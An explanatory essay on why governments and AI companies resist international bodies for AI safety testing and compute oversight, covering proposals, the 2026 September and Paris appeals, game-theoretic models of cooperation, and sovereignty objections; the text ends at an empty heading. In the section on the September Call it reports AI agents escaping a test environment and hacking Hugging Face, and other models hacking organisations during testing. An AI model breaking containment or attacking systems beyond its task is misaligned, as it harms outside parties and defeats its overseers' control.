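# Why states and firms resist international bodies for AI safety testing and compute oversight

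## What an international body for AI testing or compute would do

An international body for AI safety would be an organisation, created by governments, with some authority over how companies build and release the most powerful AI systems. Some proposals would limit it to gathering scientific findings, while others would let it inspect data centres or decide who may build a new system. Researchers, governments and the heads of several AI companies have asked for such a body since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 two groups of governments signed appeals that go some way towards one. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, signed neither. No worldwide organisation can currently enter a data centre to check what its chips are doing, or make a company hand over a model for testing.

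### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary by 2026, so a rule for frontier models needs a further criterion to specify which models it covers.

That marker is often compute, the computing power, supplied by specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer takes on extra testing and reporting duties. The rule is easy to apply because developers can work out the figure before training begins. But two models trained with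 the same amount of compute can differ in what they are able to do.

Safety testing, or evaluation, uses structured trials to find out what a model can do and what it will do, especially in dangerous fields. An evaluator may test ability by giving a model a copy of a computer network and seeing whether it breaks in, or test conduct by setting a harmless task and watching whether the model goes beyond its instructions. Some proposals use a capability threshold, a level of skill at which governments must act, and only testing can establish whether a model has reached it.

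Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is keeping an agreement. For example, an outside evaluator might repeat a test rather than accept a company's statement that it tested a model, or an inspector might count the chips in a building.

### Functions, from the mildest to the most intrusive

The proposals combine six functions, ranging roughly from those a government would hardly notice to those it would regard as a serious loss of control.

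| Function | What the body would do | What a state or firm would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing science | Collect and publish evidence on capabilities and risks | Little beyond lending experts and data |
| Agreeing test methods | Set common tests, standards and categories of incident | Pressure to test and report in the agreed way |
| Testing models | Run its own trials of models, before or after release | Outsiders' access to unreleased products |
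| Certifying national regulators | Judge whether a country's rules and enforcement meet a standard | A foreign verdict on its own law, with consequences for trade |
| Inspecting data centres | Check chips and training runs, on site or from a distance | Inspectors or monitoring equipment in sensitive buildings |
| Licensing or capping training | Permit, limit or forbid training above a threshold | Loss of the last word on which models to build |

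The middle of the order is open to dispute. Certification is less intrusive for a firm than direct testing, because no foreign official has to see its models. But a government may find certification harder to accept, because the international body would be judging that government's own regulator.

CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported on 13 October 2026 that about 400 scientists in 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called for a body that sets containment standards (rules for how developers isolate a model under test) and keeps a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep new frontier models physically cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. This proposal is near the mild end, and much of the work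 resembles what standards bodies and accident registries do in other industries, but it would still require firms to report their failures to an outsider.

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short plan by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the AI company OpenAI, proposes an international authority for any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the civilian use of nuclear material. It should deal with risks to human survival and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country. Before any agency existed, companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could follow.

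A 2025 appeal for international "red lines", or prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, has a similar structure. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* lists its three elements: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent oversight body. The organisers gave examples of prohibitions but left the list itself to governments, which made the appeal easier to sign but postponed the part on which governments are most likely to disagree.

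*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms. It would agree minimum standards for civilian AI, then audit whether each country has rules that meet them and enforces those rules. To penalise uncertified countries, certified ones would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from those countries, and could also stop selling them inputs for AI, such as advanced chips. The scheme borrows from civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well each state supervises its own airlines.

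The plan is attractive to a wary government because its own officials would still license and inspect its companies, and trade secrets would stay at home. But an auditor who sees a regulator's files and not the models depends on that regulator's competence and honesty. Exclusion from trade is also a far greater threat to a small importer of AI than to a country that makes the leading models, since other countries would hurt themselves by refusing that country's products. And the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could move sensitive work into military programmes.

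Most people who speak of an "IAEA for AI" mean inspection of data centres. Under nuclear safeguards, a government declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. The AI equivalent would be a declaration of large stocks of chips and large training runs. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make their scheme workable. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. It is much less certain that an inspector, or a device on the chip, could determine what the chips are computing without exposing the owner's secrets.

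The most far-reaching plans would license or cap training itself. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single institution run by its member states develop advanced AI, and that the members ban such development everywhere else. Other plans would hold back superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until somebody can build it safely. Supporters of a treaty to do this concede that it would sacrifice useful capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through verification and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence is more dangerous, but a government that doubts the danger has no reason to do so.

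### What exists now

Existing institutions fall almost entirely in the top two rows of the table. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that study and test AI, including those of Britain and the United States but none from China. Its members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They compare test methods and run joint tests. The network is not based on a treaty, and it cannot demand a model from a company, inspect a data centre or oblige a member to act on a result.

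The UN's mandate on AI governance comes from two 2024 agreements, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'* by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report on non-military AI. They may assess evidence but not prescribe policy. They have no right of access to any company's models, so they rely on what companies choose to tell them. When the panel released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies, to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

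Testing happens at the national level. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it does so by agreement with the developers and has no statutory right to a model. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the institute early access until 11 October 2026, CNA reported. So a national institute that wants to test a foreign model needs the developer's consent and, in practice, at least the tolerance of the developer's government. An international testing body without treaty powers would be in the same position.

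The European Union is the main exception. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine the provider. These powers apply to companies that offer models on the EU market, so the Commission has no authority over a model that a company trains and uses only in California or Beijing. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that contains voluntary safety measures and no formal means of enforcement.

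### The September Call and the Paris Call

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 pushed governments to ask for more. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. The cases suggested that one company's tests could harm people in other countries, and several heads of AI companies then called for slower development.

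On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations in New York. Its signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and help to give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

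The last request is cautiously worded, and some accounts overstated it. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, from the Swiss financial site cash.ch, described a body that sets binding standards and carries out checks. The signatories wrote neither "binding" nor "inspect", and "enable verification" could mean as little as publishing methods for national institutes to use. Hindustan Times noted that the appeal is not binding, founds no UN agency, sets no technical thresholds and creates no global testing regime.

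The Finnish text of 21 September has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government published the appeal a day later, by which time 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, on the technology site The Next Web. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Although Britain had not signed, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

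France issued its own appeal seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and on 9 November his office published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the September text, it binds companies as well as governments, at least morally. The signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

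On outside testing, the Paris text is weaker than the September one. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Oversight belongs to "competent national authorities". The text no longer includes the international institution. Instead, the signatories speak of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help, and what its scope could be. A company could sign this without expecting foreign inspections. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

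Sources disagree on who signed the declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc counted six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, the same nine plus Sakana AI. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gave the same six states and separately listed eight countries whose leaders had joined Macron's meeting. Those eight and France are the nine states on the Dutch list, so Dutch officials may have listed the attendees instead of the signatories, and the three disputed signatures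 are best treated as unconfirmed.

The main non-signatories were the United States, China, Google and Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

### What the objections are aimed at

Resistance to these plans can sound like a single refusal, but the people who object are often objecting to different things.

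Some critics see no need for a new body or do not want one, so stronger inspection would not answer their objections. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed, and that the EU and the US government could already act by enforcing existing law and making developers liable, as cash.ch reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act is sufficient against rogue AI systems, although the president of her Commission had signed the September appeal. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter, attributes the recent incidents mainly to poor engineering. President Donald Trump opposes AI safety measures more broadly and vowed in September to prevent the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to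 The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

Other objections concern a body's powers. A government or company may welcome common test methods but refuse to open an unreleased model to foreign staff, or fear that a body with a narrow task will later claim a wider one. The qualifications in the Paris text are consistent with these concerns. For such objections, it matters a great deal who appoints the inspectors, what they may see, and who can stop them.

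A third concern is how a rival would behave under the agreement. A government might accept every function in the table if it believed its competitor would submit to the same checks, but it might refuse even a modest one if it expected the competitor to cheat or to gain more from the agreement. Better verification can ease fears of cheating, but it does much less to reassure a government that expects its rival to gain more while following the rules.

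## Why states may refuse an agreement that would benefit them all

Two governments can both prefer a treaty to no treaty and still fail to agree on one. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. A state may fear that its rival will cheat, or may hope to cheat the rival. It may also object that the rival would gain more than it does, or prefer to let other countries pay for safety. The examples below use invented numbers to show how each failure works.

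### Temptation and distrust

Suppose two states, each home to leading AI companies, are considering a shared testing scheme. A state that joins submits its frontier models to common tests and holds back any that fail, while a state that stays out releases its models when it likes. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| The state's choice | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
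|---|---|---|
| Join | 3 | 0 |
| Stay out (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Stay out (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the reward for staying out while the rival joins. If it is 4, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Staying out is better when the rival joins (4 against 3) and also when the rival stays out (1 against 0). Let p be the chance that the rival joins. Joining is worth 3p on average, and staying out is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always higher by 1. Both states therefore stay out and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both joined. Trust does not help, because a government that is certain its rival will join can exploit it by staying out and getting 4 instead of 3.

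If the reward is only 2, the states are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each wants to join if the other joins and to stay out if the other stays out. If p is the chance that the other joins, joining is still worth 3p, but staying out is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Joining is the better choice when p exceeds one half. At 40%, joining is worth 1.2 and staying out 1.4, while at 60% the figures are 1.8 and 1.6. So two governments that both want the scheme can end up without it merely because each thinks the other will probably refuse.

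Verification can solve the assurance game, since a state that can watch its rival comply has reason to raise its estimate of p. It can also reduce the loss from a wrong guess. If early warning lets a state withdraw before it has lost much, so that joining alone yields 0.5 instead of 0, joining is the better choice when p exceeds one third.

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification changes nothing unless cheating is punished. A guaranteed penalty of 2 for staying out alone would cut that payoff from 4 to 2 and turn the dilemma into the assurance game. No court can impose such a penalty on a great power, so the more likely punishment is that the other side stops cooperating too. Suppose the states face the same choice repeatedly, and each joins until it catches the other cheating and then stays out for good. A cheater gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. If a state values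 each round at a fraction d of the one before, joining honestly is the better choice when d is at least one third. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, d must be at least about 0.58. Quick detection therefore matters a good deal, but only to states that expect later rounds and care about them.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) argues that this kind of cooperation requires patient players, endless repetition and actions that each side can observe perfectly, and that competition in AI lacks these conditions. In Dasdan's framework, a state does better by defecting whatever its rival does, so AI governance has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. That conclusion depends on the disputed value of staying out alone. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article on the security dilemma is one of Dasdan's main foundations, began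 from the stag hunt and asked what makes cooperation more likely. The same rivalry can therefore support a gloomier or a more hopeful model, depending on how much a state would gain by staying out alone.

### Relative gains

The discussion so far assumes that each state considers only its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, argued in 1988 that states also compare their gains with those of their rivals, because a partner may later use its gains against them. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is the rival's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them.

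Suppose an agreement would raise the payoff of the leader in AI from 2 to 3 and the follower's from 1 to 4. But each state also cares about the gap between the payoffs, with a weight of k. The leader's utility is then 3 − k(4 − 3), or 3 − k, if it signs, and 2 − k(1 − 2), or 2 + k, if it refuses, so it signs only if k is below one half. For example, signing gives it 2.8 and refusing 2.2 when k is 0.2, but signing gives it 2.2 and refusing 2.8 when k is 0.8. The follower's utility is 4 + k with the agreement and 1 − k without it, so it accepts at any value of k.

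The leader refuses because the agreement would take it from 1 ahead to 1 behind. Nobody cheats in this example, and perfect verification would not change the leader's answer, but different terms could. If the agreement gave the leader 4 and the follower 3, the leader would stay 1 ahead and both would accept at any k. A leader whose k is below 1.5 would also accept an even split of 3.5 each.

The terms of an agreement matter in the same way for AI. A cap on the size of training runs is hard for a leader to accept, because the leader must stop at the cap while the follower catches up. A warning system for accidents hardly changes who is ahead. Common test methods fall in between, because the weaker side may learn something from them about the stronger side's models. A government that cares about relative gains would therefore accept an international body's milder functions and resist those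 that constrain development.

The model's weak point is that nobody can observe k directly. If an analyst infers a high k from a state's refusal and then uses it to explain that refusal, the reasoning is circular. The analyst needs independent evidence of a high k, such as a government giving up some of its own income to slow a rival down.

### Free riding

Agreements among many states face a further problem, even if none of the states are rivals. In the 1990s, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, asked how large an agreement can grow when nobody can force a country to join or stay. His answer depends on whether the remaining members would keep to the agreement if one left.

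In an example with ten identical states, each state that strictly regulates its AI companies loses 3.5 units but makes all ten states safer, which is worth 1 unit to each. If all ten regulate, each gains 10 − 3.5, or 6.5. But a state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so it doesn't regulate. A group that acts together counts the benefit to all its members, so it gains from regulating only if it has at least four members.

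| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not contribute) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |

A group of four is stable because if any member left, the other three would stop contributing and the state that left would lose its 0.5. In a group of five, a member can leave knowing that the other four will carry on. It saves 3.5 and loses 1 in safety, so it gains 2.5 and ends up with 4. Members of every larger group have the same incentive to leave, so only four states contribute. The ten states together then gain 26 of a possible 65, with each of the six outsiders getting 4 and each of the four members getting 0.5. A penalty of more than 2.5 on every outsider, such as a trade restriction, would remove the incentive to leave.

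This example doesn't apply directly to AI, because its states are identical and real states differ greatly. Eight countries without frontier companies could form a stable agreement, but with the United States and China outside it, the agreement would make almost nobody safer. For the same reason, the number of signatories to the September appeal, 22, is a weak measure of its effect.

Now suppose only two states matter. Strict regulation by either one gives each of them 2, and a state that regulates still loses 3.5 by doing so. If both regulate, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one stops, the other gets 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so it stops too and both end up with 0. The pact is therefore self-enforcing as long as each state quickly notices when the other stops and responds. If a state could stop without being noticed, it would get 2 instead of 0.5 while the other kept regulating, which brings back the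 prisoner's dilemma.

Two states can watch each other more closely than ten can, and neither can expect its own refusal to go unnoticed. But states also worry about gaining less than their rivals, and the political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1991 that this worry is strongest between two states and weakens as more take part, since a loss to one rival may be a gain against another. Free riding is therefore a milder problem for AI than for climate policy, while rivalry over the lead is probably a worse one. If Washington and Beijing did agree, free riding could return, because companies might move to countries that had not.

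### The race argument

The usual case against slowing down is that a rival will not slow down, so restraint would only give the rival the lead. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the United States "must stay ahead", and that American companies at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

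The argument against slowing down alone is sound. In both versions of the testing game, a state that joins alone gets 0, less than the 1 it gets when neither joins. But supporters of an international body propose that both sides slow down, so a government needs another reason to reject a joint agreement. It might expect the rival to cheat, want to win outright, or fear that the agreement would let the rival catch up.

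Trump's remark, taken literally, supplies such a reason. If one victory decides everything, there are no later rounds in which to punish a cheat, and the reward for being the only one to stay out is enormous. But nobody has shown that a lead in AI is decisive in this sense. A few months' lead in models that competitors soon match would be worth far less and would leave plenty of later rounds. Bessent described China as probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If that is right, a modest slowdown would put little of the American lead at risk. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the race is closer. He argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes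 cooperation harder.

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents also weakens the claim that an American lead is the best defence. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that the safeguards of closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so it turned to an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The case shows that being ahead does not protect a country from its own companies' accidents, though it does not show that Chinese models are safe.

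Trump has another reason that has little to do with China. He told Fox News in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) reports that at that month's summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A government that expects strict testing to cost more than it saves would refuse even if its rival complied perfectly. In that case the governments themselves would not all expect to benefit from the agreement, so none of the three models applies. Supporters of the agreement would have to convince that government that the danger is greater than it thinks before discussing inspectors.

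Chinese leaders justify their position differently. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". On this view, an agreement is dangerous because it would freeze an American advantage.

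Xi's repeated calls for cooperation are weak evidence of what China would accept. In the relative-gains example, the follower welcomes any agreement that helps it catch up, and it has good reason to say so in public. The speeches don't show whether China would open its own laboratories.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have nonetheless begun to talk. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had held their first dialogue on AI, following a meeting between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Roytburg reported. Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. The United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. That same morning, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours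 later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The summit produced the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which the two countries are to "exchange views on risks and benefits". According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they also agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to meet again by November.

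Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on grave physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These steps would require each government to learn about incidents at its own companies and disclose some of them to a rival.

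On 10 November Bessent gave the dialogue a more ambitious purpose. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, though they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

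Six days later, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

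The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November brought two announcements, both from the American side. Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier refusals, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. China's official news agency, Xinhua, was vaguer. In the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

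The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance and still have to decide what counts as a major military action.

These events fit the relative-gains model quite well. Washington agreed to talks, warnings and an unwritten principle, none of which affects the American lead. In the week of the summit, it also strengthened the chip controls, which protect that lead but cost American companies sales. This is independent evidence for the model, since a government indifferent to China's progress would have little reason to give up the income. But the controls also limit what Chinese forces could do with the chips, so they may reflect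 fear of a particular military use more than a general concern about who is ahead. Washington may also have accepted the modest agreements simply because they required little of it.

### Could shared danger change the game?

Supporters of an international body reply that the race argument overstates the gain from racing ahead alone, because a state that does so may build the system that harms it. Suppose that staying out alone would bring a state a payoff of 4 if all went well, but carries a 10% chance of an accident that reduces its payoff by 20. Its average payoff falls to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument when he told the Security Council that no nation could manage AI alone. He proposed starting with a commitment that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons,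 and building verification afterwards.

The reply is right about the structure, but it holds only if both governments believe in the danger. If one of them puts the chance of the accident at 2%, staying out alone is still worth 3.6 to it, more than the 3 from joint restraint, so it will stay out. Once the other government understands this, it does better to stay out too, however alarmed it is, and no agreement is reached.

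Bessent's comments on military AI suggest that he sees at least part of the problem as an assurance game. He said that human control over major operations had nothing to do with competition, so presumably neither side would want to abandon it alone. If so, the lack of monitoring is less serious than it looks. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its opponents. If acting faster gives the army an advantage, it has a motive to leave humans out of those decisions.

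The most useful evidence would come from an offer that requires a government to give something up. A government in an assurance game should be willing to accept strict tests if its rival does the same, and to let the rival check. If a government refused reliable mutual checks that imposed little burden, the temptation to defect or a concern with relative gains would be the likelier explanation, although fear of what inspectors might learn could also explain the refusal. Changing the terms would help distinguish these motives. A government that rejects equal limits but accepts limits that preserve the existing gap is concerned with relative gains. One that rejects both, even with good verification, either hopes to win outright or does not believe that the danger justifies the limits.

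If a state showed restraint alone, that would suggest it finds caution worthwhile whatever its rival does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg took this as evidence against the claim that companies are locked in a race. But OpenAI was dealing with failures of its own systems, which does not show that it would give up a lead for the general good.

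The incident channel could provide a smaller test sooner. A government that reports an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies before the other side discovers it makes a real sacrifice for shared safety. A channel that carries only complaints about the other country's models would require no sacrifice from its users and would be consistent with any of the games.

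## Loss of sovereignty

A government that trusts its rival to keep an agreement may still refuse to sign because it wants final authority over its own laws, companies and territory. An inspection agency would take away some of that authority even if every member complied. American officials have made this objection central to their case against global AI governance, and China attaches a similar condition to its support for international bodies.

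### What a sovereignty cost is

A sovereignty cost is what a state loses in freedom to decide for itself when it accepts an obligation or delegates authority to an international body. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal analysed these costs in a 2000 article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, which compares agreements on three dimensions:

- Obligation is the legal force of a commitment. A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, while a state that ignores a declaration only embarrasses itself.
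- Precision is how exactly the rules define what a state must do. "Give notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations" is precise, and "develop AI responsibly" is not.
- Delegation is the authority that members give a third party to interpret the rules, check compliance, settle disputes or write new rules.

An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another. Of the arrangements in the table below, only the September appeal exists. The entries for the others would depend on how governments drafted them.

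| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The September appeal | None | Low | None |
| A treaty to report accidents, with no organisation | High | High | None |
| Certification of national regulators | High | Medium | Medium |
| Inspection of data centres | High | High | High |
| Licensing of training runs | High | Low at first | Very high |

Abbott and Snidal considered delegation the largest source of costs that states fail to foresee, because an agency or court will face cases that its founders never imagined. Precise rules limit both a government's room to interpret its duties in its own favour and the agency's room to expand those duties. A licensing body that may refuse any "unsafe" training run has far more power over its members than one that applies a published list of tests.

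States' willingness to give up control also depends on the subject. They give up control over technical standards quite easily, but are much more reluctant when an agreement affects national security or the relation between a government and its citizens. Frontier AI involves all three.

According to Abbott and Snidal, states weigh the loss of sovereignty against what they get in return, above all more believable promises from other states. An agreement that reduces a state's sovereignty may therefore still be worth joining.

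### Three meanings of "AI sovereignty"

Politicians use "AI sovereignty" to mean at least three things. Legal sovereignty is a state's right to make its own laws and answer to no higher authority. Territorial control is its ability to decide what happens within its borders, including who may enter a data centre. Technological self-sufficiency is the ability to build and run AI without foreign suppliers.

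In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) uses "sovereignty" to mean self-sufficiency, or domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy behind AI. He calls it strong if all of these are domestic and weak if trusted allies control some of them. By this measure, most countries have weak sovereignty at best. But a country that runs American models on American chips under its own law, in a building its own police can enter, keeps all of its legal sovereignty. An international inspector would affect a country's legal sovereignty and territorial control but not its self-sufficiency.

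American officials have tried to separate sovereignty from self-sufficiency. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told governments in Delhi in February 2026 that complete self-containment is "unrealistic for any country". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he defines "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" while charting a national course. By best-in-class technology he meant American technology. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered it as an alternative to building every layer of the supply chain at home.

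This argument has some merit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that many panellists in Delhi recognised that most countries would struggle to reach the scale needed for foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, and preferred to focus on specific national needs. But the two officials apply a looser standard to their customers than to their own country. They ask partners to depend on foreign chips, which the supplier's government can restrict, yet Kratsios describes joining an international body as a possible "sacrifice of national self-determination". Their best defence is that a supplier has no legal authority over its customer, which is true but will not reassure a government that has no other supplier.

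### The American argument

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Kratsios said that the American people's representatives "will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and told other governments to do the same for theirs, as Anews reported. In Delhi he had said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. Together the two speeches contain this argument:

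1. Elected representatives should make the rules that bind a people.
2. An international body does not answer to that people's voters.
3. So each country should regulate AI for itself.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the body would make rules, rather than test models or report facts, and that national rules are enough to deal with the danger.

Other officials have extended the argument. At the June meeting where Helberg spoke, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called AI global governance at the UN and in China's new organisation a "myth" to dispel. Helberg had said earlier that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulation, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. A law has extraterritorial reach when it affects conduct outside the country that made it. European rules can do this when an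 American company changes a product everywhere to sell it in Europe. Helberg's objection is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's advice that other governments regulate for their own people, because some European rules made for that purpose will inevitably affect the companies that sell to Europeans.

The administration does take part in international arrangements on AI if they have little legal force. The June meeting was part of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI and its supply chains. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members, and says that 35 economies signed a joint statement on AI opportunity alongside the summit. Critics have called the initiative non-binding and unfocused, but the lack of binding rules is an advantage for a government that wants partners without giving anyone authority over it.

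### What the United States offers instead

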